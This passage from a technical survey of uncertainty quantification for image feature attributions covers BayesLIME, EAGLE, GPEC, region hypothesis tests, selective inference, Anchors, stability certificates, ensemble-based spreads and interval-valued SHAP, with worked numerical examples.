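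They did not test images, but the method should carry over to superpixels. A batch of 400 is enough to fit 50 attributions, whereas scoring each of the 50,176 pixels in a small photograph would take more than 50,000 queries per batch. A later method, *SIM-Shapley* (2025), updates the attributions repeatedly instead of solving one regression. Its variance shrinks by a constant factor with each update, which also helps the user decide when to stop.

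### Choosing which pictures to query

If each query takes a lot of time or money, it helps to choose pictures that reduce the uncertainty quickly. Slack and colleagues favour pictures for which the current linear formula's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, their method needed about 300 queries to bring the attributions within a total distance of 0.1 of the long-run values, compared with 450 for random pictures.

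*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, from March 2026, improves on this with a method called EAGLE. It uses the same regression as BayesLIME but picks the pictures with the largest expected information gain, which is

½ log(1 + π(z) · zᵀVz).

The term zᵀVz is large when a picture includes superpixels whose attributions are still uncertain, and π(z) is large when the picture is close to the original. Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty zᵀVz of 0.3 and a weight π(z) of 0.3, and another has 0.2 and 0.9. BayesLIME's rule selects the first because its uncertainty is higher and the rule does not use the weight. EAGLE selects the second, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is twice 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

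The experiments covered four tabular datasets (COMPAS, German Credit, Adult Income and measurements from the Magic gamma-ray telescope) and two image datasets (MNIST, with 20 superpixels per image, and ImageNet, with 50). Each explanation used up to 500 queries. To measure stability, the researchers ran each method repeatedly and compared the five most important features from every pair of runs, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

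| Method | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| GLIME | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| EAGLE | 0.861 | 0.825 |

GLIME, which samples pictures closer to the original, was more stable than EAGLE on ImageNet and much less stable on MNIST. EAGLE came first on three of the four tabular datasets and second on COMPAS. It was also faster than BayesLIME, taking 7 seconds instead of 35 for an ImageNet photograph.

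EAGLE needed only 310 to 390 queries to shrink the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. Uncertainty here is measured by the size of V, which depends on the pictures and their weights but not on the model's scores. One could choose all of EAGLE's pictures before querying the model. The savings therefore show that the pictures are well chosen for fitting a linear formula, but they would be the same for a model that no linear formula fits.

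EAGLE's theoretical bound on the error likewise assumes that the model is linear apart from random noise. If it isn't, the attributions depend on which pictures the method queries, and choosing them by a rule may lead to different values than choosing them at random. Slack and colleagues checked this for their own selection rule. After about 1,000 queries, the attributions were a total distance of 0.06 from the long-run values for random pictures, so the effect was small for the photographs they tested.

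### Agreement about rank

Heatmap readers often want to know only which region matters most. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, therefore measure uncertainty about how the superpixels rank in importance. They fit LIME many times on resampled sets of pictures, rank the superpixels in each fit, and treat each fit as a judge ranking the same contestants.

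For each superpixel they report its mean rank and its ordinal consensus. The consensus is 1 if all fits give the same rank, about 0.5 if the ranks are spread evenly, and close to 0 if the fits are split between the highest and lowest ranks. The mean rank alone may not reveal such a split. With eight superpixels, one that half of the fits rank first and half rank last has a mean rank of 4.5, the same as one that half rank fourth and half rank fifth. They also measure agreement across the whole image with Kendall's W, which takes into account how close the ranks are, and Fleiss' kappa, which counts only identical ranks as agreement.

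In a photograph of a bird from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, one superpixel was clearly the most important and another clearly the least, but the order of the other six was uncertain. Using more queries in each fit raised the agreement between fits, while adding more fits only gave a steadier estimate of that agreement. A user who wants a more certain explanation should therefore use more queries in each fit rather than run more fits.

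Ranks discard the size of the attributions, so two superpixels that swap places may differ by 0.001 or by 0.1. Schulz and colleagues also suggest using the agreement to compare ways of dividing a picture into superpixels. This is risky because each division defines different features, and the division with the most agreement may simply merge the regions that were hard to tell apart.

Their measure also mixes two kinds of variation. They explain a group of five separately trained networks and let a randomly chosen one answer each query, so disagreement between the networks acts as extra noise in the regression. With enough queries this noise averages out, so high agreement at the end doesn't show that the five networks rely on the same regions.

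### Pictures near a complicated decision boundary

An attribution can be exact for one input and still poorly describe how the model treats a slightly different one. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. If the boundary between the two possible diagnoses is very jagged near them, the most important feature may be cholesterol for one and sodium for the other.

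Their method, GPEC, uses a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points and becomes less certain when no similar point is available. The known values are attributions for a set of training cases. For each feature, the variance at a new case x is

k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + D)⁻¹k,

where k lists the similarities between x and the training cases, K holds the similarities among the training cases, and D has the sampling variance of each known attribution on its diagonal. That variance can come from BayesSHAP or from running the explainer several times.

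Hill and colleagues define similarity in a new way. They find points on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between two classes, and measure the distances between them along the boundary. These distances are longer when the boundary is jagged. Two cases count as similar if the boundary points near one are a short distance along the boundary from those near the other.

With a single training case and similarities from 0 to 1, the formula becomes 1 − k²/(1 + d), where k is the similarity and d is the sampling variance. If d is 0.05 and k is 0.9, the formula gives a variance of 0.23. If a more jagged boundary lowers k to 0.3, the result rises to 0.91.

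The attributions don't appear in this formula. The similarity function sets the scale of the result, so a user can't convert it into an interval such as ±0.04 around an attribution. The result is better read as a warning that explanations of nearby pictures may look quite different.

Hill and colleagues tested whether GPEC's uncertainty falls when they train smoother models. With a stronger penalty on the network's weights, GPEC's average uncertainty on MNIST fell from 0.236 to 0.078. BayesSHAP's uncertainty, which ignores the boundary, fell by about the same proportion, from 0.025 to 0.008, so this isn't strong evidence that the boundary matters. The difference between the methods was clearer on census data, where GPEC's value fell from 1.57 to 1.16 and BayesSHAP's stayed at 0.037. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly changed GPEC's value (0.029 to 0.028).

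Once trained, GPEC took 13 seconds for 100 MNIST images, while BayesSHAP took nearly 12 hours. But training requires locating the decision boundary, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that doing this accurately can take a lot of computation.

### A narrow interval around a misleading score

The intervals from BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and Covert and Lee's batches are meant to contain the attribution that the same explainer would give with unlimited queries. They don't measure how well that attribution describes the model.

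Suppose a photograph has 20 superpixels, but only A, which contains the horse's head, and B, which contains its legs, affect the model's score for "horse". The score is 0.9 if both are visible and 0.1 otherwise. We query the model on random copies of the photograph, covering each superpixel half of the time, and fit a linear formula to the scores, weighting all copies equally. With enough queries, the formula approaches −0.1 + 0.4 if A is visible + 0.4 if B is visible.

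| Visible | Model's score | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The formula is off by exactly 0.2 for every score. As in the earlier calculation, 400 queries give A an interval of about 0.4 ± 0.039, and 40,000 queries give 0.4 ± 0.0039. But uncovering A raises the score by 0.8 if B is visible and has no effect if B is covered, so it never changes the score by 0.4.

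The attribution of 0.400 is also correct as a Shapley value, which averages 0 and 0.8. Its tiny error does not make it a precise estimate of the effect of removing A.

BayesLIME does signal the problem, because it estimates the size of the misses separately from the attributions. Slack and colleagues prove that more queries reduce the uncertainty about the attributions to zero, while the uncertainty of the error term settles at the linear formula's remaining misfit, which in this example is 0.2. They summarise the error term by its probability density at zero, which would be about 2 here. A density can exceed 1, so this number is hard to interpret. Showing the typical miss of 0.2 next to the interval would be more useful.

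### What a very long run can check

Slack and colleagues could test their intervals without external reference explanations because a long run of an explainer is a good reference for its own short runs. The standard error with 10,000 queries is a tenth of the standard error with 100. The error in the reference therefore adds only 1% to the variance of the difference between the two runs, which lowers the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval by about 0.1 percentage points. This effect is too small to explain BayesSHAP's 89.2% coverage on the broccoli photographs.

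Long runs can also correct such intervals by the same offline calibration that tabular methods use. Running 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 photographs takes under three hours at 1,000 queries a second. For each photograph, one divides the short run's error by its estimated standard error, then finds the multiple of the standard error that covers the error in 95% of cases. If the errors on the broccoli photographs are roughly normal, this multiple would be about 2.4 instead of 1.96.

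This works for sampling error because more queries reduce it. The long run uses the same baseline, superpixels, weights and linear formula as the short one, so comparing the two can't reveal problems with any of these. If the baseline is another tagged photograph, for example, the interval for the source tag narrows around zero as the number of queries grows, even for the Fisher-vector model. More queries also don't protect against a model built to behave differently on partly covered inputs. Slack and colleagues expect their own methods to be vulnerable to this attack.

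## Statistical tests and stability certificates for a single image

Error bars suit questions about the size of an attribution, but users often have a yes-or-no question. For example, they may ask whether the source tag affected the prediction for a photograph, or whether the model would still predict "horse" against a different background. To test such a claim directly, the user chooses a way to alter the picture at random, queries the model on the altered pictures, and counts how often the results contradict the claim. Standard statistics then give an error rate for the claim, without a correct explanation to compare against.

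### Replacing one region 99 times

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, replace a region of the image with plausible alternatives and check whether the model's score for the original image is unusually high compared with its scores for the altered images. Their null hypothesis is that the original score comes from a distribution that tends to give values no higher than the scores for the altered images. The test has four steps.

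1. Record the model's score for the predicted class on the original picture.
2. Use a generative model to fill the region K times, each time with content that fits the rest of the picture.
3. Count the filled pictures that score at least as high as the original.
4. Report the p-value, (count + 1) / (K + 1).

If 3 of 99 filled pictures score at least as high as the original, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If the region's original content were just one more draw from the generative model, the probability of a p-value of 0.04 or less would be at most 4%. This follows from the rank argument behind conformal prediction, with the filled pictures in place of calibration images. If the model being explained does not use the region, all the scores are equal and the p-value is 1.

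A low p-value means the region is unusual compared with its replacements, but a region can affect the model without being unusual. Suppose the generative model was trained on the horse photographs and includes a source tag in a fifth of its replacements. The Fisher-vector model scores those replacements about as high as the original. The p-value can then fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and a test at the 5% level misses the tag about three times out of four.

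Testing one region at a time can also miss a region the model relies on. In a photograph of two impalas, a faster version of the test selected the animal on the right, while LIME selected the one on the left. Replacing the left impala barely changed the prediction, but the model may still rely on it when the right one is missing, and a test that always leaves the right one in place can't detect this. Burns and colleagues take the result as a sign that LIME had picked a feature the model does not use, which is too strong a conclusion.

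### Fifty superpixels and 50,000 queries

If none of a picture's 50 superpixels matters, testing each at the 5% level gives 2.5 false findings on average. The Bonferroni correction tests each superpixel at 0.05/50 = 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. With K replacements per superpixel, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 replacements per superpixel, or 49,950 queries in total.

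The 50,000 queries take 50 seconds at 1,000 a second. The generative model also has to produce all the replacements, at a tenth of a second each, which takes 83 minutes for one photograph.

Burns and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/50, and reports the superpixels with the i smallest p-values. A single finding still needs a p-value of at most 0.001, but if ten superpixels matter, p-values of 0.01 are enough for all ten. Since 99 replacements per superpixel can produce a p-value that small, the number of queries falls to 4,950. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter variant allows any dependence, but for 50 tests it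 divides the thresholds by about 4.5.

### The image experiment

The generative model that Burns and colleagues used on photographs was too slow for even this, so they devised a test that replaces each region only once and records how much the score falls. For a region that doesn't matter, a fall is as likely as a rise of the same size, so the number of large rises indicates how many of the large falls are due to chance. If the score falls by at least 2 for 20 regions and rises by at least 2 for 3 regions, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/20 = 20%.

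The extra 1 in this formula means that, at a 20% limit, the test selects either no patches or at least five. It is therefore of little use for a single picture with two or three important regions.

Burns and colleagues applied the test to 50 ImageNet photographs, explaining the predictions of the Inception v3 network. They drew 222 boxes by hand around objects, parts of objects and background. The test selected 72 of them, with the expected share of false selections limited to 20%. If that limit held, up to about 14 of the 72 would be false on average, but nobody knows which ones. An automatic procedure, based partly on an object detector, produced 169 boxes, of which the test selected 50.

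The proof requires the score changes to be independent, which is doubtful for patches in the same picture, so it does not establish that the limit held. For independent pictures with at most N patches each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most N times the target. The 50 pictures had 222 hand-drawn boxes, so at least one picture had five or more. The bound for these boxes is therefore at least 5 × 20% = 100%, which any false discovery rate satisfies.

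Results were more encouraging in simulations with known answers. With a 20% target, the false discovery rate never exceeded 13.9% for the full test or 21.2% for the one-replacement test.

The selections were also sensitive to the exact position of the boxes. When Burns and colleagues shifted the automatic boxes diagonally by one pixel and repeated the test, the average overlap between selections, measured as for EAGLE's feature lists, was 0.749, equivalent to two selections of 50 boxes sharing about 43. Unrealistic replacements also caused some findings, such as the selection of a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an airship.

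### Testing the region that the heatmap picked

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) argue in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* that Burns and colleagues biased their test by looking at the picture to choose candidate regions. The same bias arises when someone computes a heatmap and then tests only its brightest region.

Suppose a scan has 100 patches of pure noise, and the brightness of each follows a standard normal distribution. A patch chosen in advance has a 5% chance of exceeding the usual test limit of 1.645, but the brightest of the 100 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

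Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with cases in which the same region would have been selected. If the brightest patch has a value of 2.5 and the runner-up 2.3, the ordinary p-value is 0.006. But the patch would not have been the brightest if its value were below 2.3, so it should be compared only with values above 2.3 from a standard normal distribution. Since 58% of those exceed 2.5, the selective p-value is 0.58. If the brightest patch had a value of 4.5 instead, the selective p-value would be 0.0003. As *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) explains, conditioning on the selection lets us treat the hypothesis as if it had been fixed in advance.

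With a neural network, it is harder to determine when the selection would stay the same. Miwa and colleagues compare the average brightness of the highlighted region in a patient's scan with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. They vary this difference and hold everything else in the two scans constant. Many image networks consist of piecewise linear operations, so each heatmap value is also a piecewise linear function of the difference. The method can therefore calculate exactly which values lead the network to highlight the same region, and it restricts the normal distribution to those values.

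In simulations with pure noise, the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, but the ordinary test did not. For one real brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00 and the selective test gave 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, the selective test gave a p-value of 0.0002.

The null hypothesis for these p-values is that the highlighted region has the same average signal in both scans. It can be false even if the region had no effect on the network's prediction. A doctor may want to know whether the highlighted tissue is abnormal, but the test doesn't show whether the heatmap is faithful to the model.

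The method also assumes normally distributed noise of known variance and a suitable reference image, such as a scan of the same organ that can be aligned with the first. Two photographs of horses differ almost everywhere, so rejecting the null hypothesis would reveal little. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) extends the method to transformers, and *si4onnx* (2025) provides a Python package for it.

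A simpler remedy for the replacement test is a Bonferroni correction for all 50 regions, which covers whichever region the user chooses to examine, provided that the regions' outlines don't depend on the image. A fixed grid meets this condition, but superpixels do not.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, test the opposite claim, that a region is enough for the prediction whatever surrounds it. For images, they keep a set of superpixels and cover the rest with another picture. The set's precision is the probability that the model predicts the original class for such a composite. They call a set an anchor if its precision is at least 95%, and they aim to establish this with 95% confidence.

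The search starts with no superpixels and adds one at a time, keeping the ten most promising sets at each stage. It uses most of its queries on sets that are hard to rank. Such a search always finds an anchor eventually, because the whole image is trivially one.

The anchor for a photograph of a beagle consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% probability in composites that placed these parts underwater, in the sky or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such composites are quite unrealistic and that anchors for different images can't be compared. They give no precision figures for images, but on tables, anchors gave the right prediction for 93.4% to 99.7% of the unseen rows they applied to.

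The search also tries many sets and keeps one that did well, so luck may inflate that set's estimated precision, as with the brightest patch. Testing the final anchor on new composites avoids this problem. If the anchor's precision were below 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. An anchor that passes 59 out of 59 new tests therefore has a precision of at least 95% with 95% confidence, however the search found it.

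### How often the prediction survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test the stability of an explanation produced by another method. They cover everything outside the highlighted patches, then uncover a random selection of up to r more patches. The stability rate is the probability that the model's prediction stays the same. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME highlighted, but uncovering three more changed its prediction to "coral reef".

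Estimating the stability rate is like estimating the bias of a coin. For N independent selections, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable probability of a mistake, δ, and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, 150 queries are enough (ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8). For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 are enough (ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8). The number doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network.

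Most of the increase comes from the smaller error. Keeping the error at 0.1 and raising the confidence to 99% would take only 265 queries.

With 150 queries, the estimate is still rough. If the prediction stays the same in 141 of them, the observed rate is 0.94, but the true rate could be as low as 0.84. An exact binomial calculation from the same queries would raise this lower limit to about 0.90.

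Older certificates are meant to guarantee hard stability, which means that no selection of up to r patches changes the prediction. With 147 covered patches, checking all of the about 530,000 selections of up to three patches takes nine minutes at 1,000 queries a second, and checking all selections of up to five takes more than six days. Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, avoid this search by replacing the model with a smoothed one, which averages the model's predictions on many randomly masked copies of the picture. If each copy keeps a quarter of the patches, the certificate can cover at most two extra patches. It also applies only to the smoothed model, which is less accurate than the original.

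Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling test for hard stability, but passing it does not prove that every selection preserves the prediction. If all of 22 random selections preserve the prediction, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of selections change it. For selections of up to three extra patches, 10% is about 53,000 selections.

### Stability on 2,000 ImageNet pictures

For the image experiments, Jin and colleagues divided each of 2,000 ImageNet pictures into 196 square patches and kept the 49 with the highest attributions. They tested a vision transformer and two ResNets, using 150 queries for each certificate. Explanations from LIME and SHAP were the most stable, followed by those from two gradient-based methods, and randomly chosen patches were the least stable. Like FastSHAP in the fidelity tests, LIME and SHAP may have an advantage because they work with partly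 covered pictures.

The random baseline makes this comparison more informative than Alkhatib and Lowry's, which had none. But an explanation can have a high stability rate without preserving the original prediction, because the test compares each new prediction with the one for the highlighted patches alone. If the network predicts "coral reef" from those patches and continues to do so as others are added, the explanation is perfectly stable, even if the network predicts "sea turtle" for the full picture. Running the network once more, on the full picture, would reveal the mismatch.

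The stability rate treats every selection of up to r patches as equally likely, so it mostly reflects the sizes with the most possible selections. When r is 2, nearly 99% of the selections contain exactly two patches. When r is 100, most contain about 74, half of the 147 covered patches, and hardly any contain more than 92. The stability rate for r = 100 is therefore almost unaffected by what happens when the picture is nearly complete. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that would avoid this, which is to measure the rate separately for each number of added patches and report the lowest.

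*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies the heatmap itself, checking pixel by pixel that a smoothed version stays the same under small changes to the picture. An explainer that always highlighted the centre would pass this test, so the study also measures how well the heatmaps locate objects and how faithful they are to the model.

### One picture or an average over pictures

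Anchors and stability certificates apply to a single image, whereas Alkhatib and Lowry's thresholds are meant to achieve an average success rate over many images. Suppose the retained regions preserve the class in 95 of 100 images when grey covers the rest of each image. For one of those 95, the region might preserve the class only 60% of the time when other images cover the rest. That region would count as a success in the calibration but would not be an anchor.

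The randomness in a single-image certificate comes from the alterations that the user generates. The certificate is therefore valid for any image, even one unlike anything in the training data. Calibration relies on randomness in the images instead, so its guarantee can fail when new images differ from the calibration images. However, the certificate holds only for the chosen kind of alteration, so a region that passes with superimposed photographs may fail with a blurred background. Each new image also needs its own queries to the model.

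The two approaches can be combined by covering the rest of each calibration image with a randomly chosen photograph instead of grey, and then selecting the threshold with *Learn then Test*. One random photograph per calibration image is enough, because averaging over the images also averages over the backgrounds. The guarantee would then limit how often the class changes for a new image with a new random background, without requiring more queries.

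## Spread across retrained or randomised models

Error bars, tests and certificates for a single image treat the trained network as fixed, so they don't measure how much a heatmap varies between equally accurate networks. Researchers can measure this variation without a reference explanation by training several networks, explaining each one's prediction for the same image, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the attributions at every pixel.

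### Two pixels and five networks

Suppose five networks give one pixel the attributions 0.30, 0.34, 0.26, 0.32 and 0.28, and another pixel 0.02, −0.02, 0.03, −0.01 and 0.03.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.11 |
| Second pixel | 0.01 | 0.023 | 2.3 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The second pixel has the smaller standard deviation, but it counts for the class in some networks and against it in others, and the ratio reveals this.

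The ratio is unstable when the mean is near zero. If the fifth network gave the second pixel −0.02 instead of 0.03, the standard deviation would still be 0.023, but the mean would be zero and the ratio undefined. Many pixels in a photograph have attributions close to zero, so a map of the ratio can be brightest at unimportant pixels. It is safer to show the ratio only for pixels whose mean exceeds some minimum.

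Five networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the attributions are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the first pixel's standard deviation runs from 0.019 to 0.091.

### What varies and what stays fixed

A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. In a bootstrap, each model trains on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the original training set, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Both methods multiply the computation needed for training by the number of models.

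Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Normally all the units are on after training, but if dropout stays on, the same picture gets a different heatmap each time. DropConnect does the same with individual weights. Flipout trains a network that has a normal distribution for each weight and draws new weights for every query.

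| What varies | What stays fixed | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Model and explainer | Sampling error |
| Training data of an explainer network | Model | Dependence on the explainer's training data |
| Model's starting weights | Model's training data | Dependence on chance in training |
| Model's training data | Training method | How firmly the data determine the attribution |
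| Units switched off | Trained weights | Dependence on particular units |

A hospital that has installed one network needs the first two kinds of spread, and a scientist studying a disease needs the next two. Dropout doesn't fit either case exactly, because the installed network runs with all its units on, and the thinned networks that dropout produces at best approximate the other networks that fit the training data.

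If the hospital uses the whole ensemble and averages its scores, the mean of the members' Shapley values is exactly the Shapley value for the averaged score, because Shapley values are linear in the model's output. Differences between the members' Shapley values are then not an error in that explanation.

### Ensembles and dropout on CIFAR-10 and FER+

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested deep ensembles, dropout, DropConnect and Flipout on small image networks, using CIFAR-10 and FER+, a set of facial expression photographs. The numbers below come from their 2024 preprint of the same title.

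They combined each method with two explainers. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the line from a baseline to the image, much like GradientSHAP with a single fixed baseline. Guided Backpropagation passes the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative signals on the way.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude from example heatmaps that Guided Backpropagation has the lower uncertainty of the two explainers and gives "highly confident" explanations with any of the four methods. But the explainers compute different quantities, and one can vary less than the other without being closer to what the model depends on. The printed formula for the standard deviation also lacks a square root. If the researchers computed it as printed, the coefficient of variation would change with the scale of the heatmaps.

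Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also adapted two common scores for heatmaps. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class score as pixels are removed from the most to the least important, so a low value is good. The insertion score is the same area when pixels are restored to a noisy picture, most important first, so a high value is good. They calculated both scores twice, once ordering the pixels by their mean attribution and once by their standard deviation. These are the averages over the ten CIFAR-10 classes for the deep ensemble.

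| Explainer | Pixels ordered by | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mean | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | Standard deviation | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The uncertainty map does about as well as the importance map, and slightly better on deletion. This is probably because large attributions vary more in absolute terms than small ones, so the two maps highlight similar pixels. A user who ignored pixels with a high standard deviation would then often ignore the pixels that matter most. The scores also can't show whether the standard deviations are the right size, because doubling them all wouldn't change the order of the pixels.

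According to the preprint, frogs generally had the best explanations and dogs the worst. This is true for insertion, where the ensemble with Guided Backpropagation scored 0.86 on frogs and 0.30 on dogs. The order reverses for deletion, where lower is better and frogs scored 0.65 and dogs 0.41. Perhaps the networks gave "frog" a high score for most damaged frog pictures, which would raise both scores regardless of the heatmap. On FER+ there was no general pattern, and with Flipout the class score sometimes rose as supposedly important pixels were removed.

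Another problem with FER+ is that the networks may predict different classes for the same face. Averaging a heatmap for "surprise" with one for "happiness" mixes disagreement about the class with disagreement about the evidence. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro tried explaining the score for the true class instead of the predicted one, which changed their example heatmaps very little. They suggest that most networks may already have predicted the true class.

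### Retraining only the explainer

One can measure uncertainty about a network already in use by retraining the explainer instead of the network. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) train explainer networks to predict how much a model's error grows when one feature is masked. For each labelled training image, they compute the model's loss with and without each feature and scale the differences to sum to 1. The explainer network learns to produce these scores directly from the image.

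They then repeat the training on M bootstrap samples. The median of the M scores is the attribution, and the range between their 5% and 95% quantiles is a 90% interval. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) applies a similar method to single neurons. It resamples the images used to identify a neuron's concept and counts how often each concept comes up.

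Schwab and Karlen tested whether the intervals are wider where the attributions are worse. They explained the outputs of a classifier that distinguishes handwritten eights from threes, using 100 unseen digits. For the most important 2.5% of pixels, they measured the true effect of masking and compared each pixel's true rank with its rank from the explainer. Interval width correlated with the rank error significantly better than random widths did, even with only five explainers, and the correlation was stronger with 100 explainers.

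This correlation doesn't show that the intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, since intervals ten times narrower would have the same correlation. With five explainers, the intervals could hardly reach 90%, because by the rank argument, the score of a sixth explainer trained the same way has only a 4 in 6 (67%) chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the five scores.

Offline calibration could correct the widths, because the correct values take little compute here. A digit has 784 pixels, so masking each in turn takes 785 queries, including one for the whole picture. At 1,000 queries a second, computing these values for 1,000 digits would take 13 minutes. The quantity is quick to compute because it is simple, but it can miss features that substitute for each other, like the two impalas when only one is replaced at a time.

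### Attributions that the training data support

In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) distinguish auditing a trained model from using it for scientific inquiry. For scientific inquiry, they want an interval that contains the unknown attribution of the best possible model, and they propose three ways to construct one.

The most cautious approach is to consider every model that fits the training data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Suppose that, with 95% probability, every model's average loss on the training data is within ε of its true average loss. Then the model with the lowest true loss has a training loss at most 2ε above the lowest training loss of any model. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest attribution among all models within this margin. Finding those extremes exactly is difficult, so Marx and colleagues approximate them by training models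 to have both a low loss and an extreme attribution.

A Bayesian alternative is to place a prior over models, draw models from the posterior given the training data, and take quantiles of their attributions. Drawing exactly from the posterior usually requires too much computation for neural networks.

The third way is a form of conformal prediction.

1. Draw an artificial model from the prior and compute its attribution.
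2. Let it generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a model on these labels and compute that model's attribution.
4. Record the distance between the two attributions.
5. Repeat this 99 times, take the 95th smallest distance, and extend the interval by this amount on each side of the attribution from the real trained model.

The artificial model generated the labels, so its attribution is correct by construction. This provides the reference explanations that calibration needs, but only for artificial models. The 95% coverage is an average over models drawn from the prior, so it depends on the prior being reasonable.

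Marx and colleagues tested the intervals on artificial data with three features, the first two correlated at 0.99. They used 100 known linear models, each with 100 training cases, and aimed for 95% coverage. For comparison, they measured the plain spread over refitted models.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over refitted models | 50.7 | 0.25 |
| All models with a low enough loss | 100.0 | 3.93 |
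| Draws from the posterior | 95.0 | 0.97 |
| Calibration on artificial models | 96.0 | 1.05 |

When the prior had the wrong mean, coverage fell to 75% for the posterior draws and rose to 99% for the conformal intervals.

Marx and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 MNIST digits and calculated conformal intervals for the attribution of every pixel in a handwritten two. The intervals narrowed as the training set grew and were negligible with 10,000 digits. But they acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the prior for the network's weights, and a sensible prior is hard to choose. Coverage also can't be checked on MNIST, because nobody knows the correct attributions for the process that produced the digits.

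### Agreement on a wrong value

The refitted models covered the correct value only half the time, probably in large part because they shared a bias. Marx and colleagues refitted their models with ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first feature, with a coefficient of 1, and the second feature is almost a copy of the first. The squares of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 0.5, while the squares of the correct coefficients, 1 and 0, sum to 1. The penalty therefore pulls every refit towards the same wrong split, and the refits can agree closely while being far from the truth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated, and image networks are often trained with the same kind of penalty.

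The explainer can also add a bias, as Saliency does for the flattened curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Suppose retraining gives five versions of the curve, with 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 in place of the 5. Their Saliency attributions have a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of only 0.004, even though all five are far too low, so the spread does not measure this bias.

In general, each attribution is the sum of the correct value, a bias common to all the models, and a deviation of its own. The standard deviation across models depends only on the last of these. An explainer whose output didn't depend on the model would have no spread, and Schwab and Karlen mention earlier research that found such explainers.

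If we retrained the Fisher-vector model five times on the same horse photographs, all five versions would presumably rely on the source tag. Their heatmaps would agree and correctly show this reliance. But a scientist would be wrong to take that agreement as evidence that the corner of a picture contains information about horses.

### Estimating the spread without retraining

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by calculating how a few extra training cases could change the model. A decision tree sends each case to a leaf, and its prediction is the share of that leaf's training cases that belong to the class. If a leaf holds 50 cases, 30 of them in the class, its prediction is 0.60. Adding two cases with unknown labels could move the prediction anywhere from 30/52 = 0.58 to 32/52 = 0.62. If the leaf held only 5 cases, 3 of them in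 the class, the range would be 0.43 to 0.71.

The structure of the tree stays fixed, so every Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions. For a single tree, the method can find the lowest and highest Shapley values exactly by adding the extra cases one at a time where they have the most effect. For one patient whom a tree classified as not diabetic, adding two cases meant that the importance of blood glucose could range from 0.133 to 0.141, and that of body mass index from 0.122 to 0.135. Either could be the most important feature, but both were clearly more important than age, which ranged from 0.053 to 0.073.

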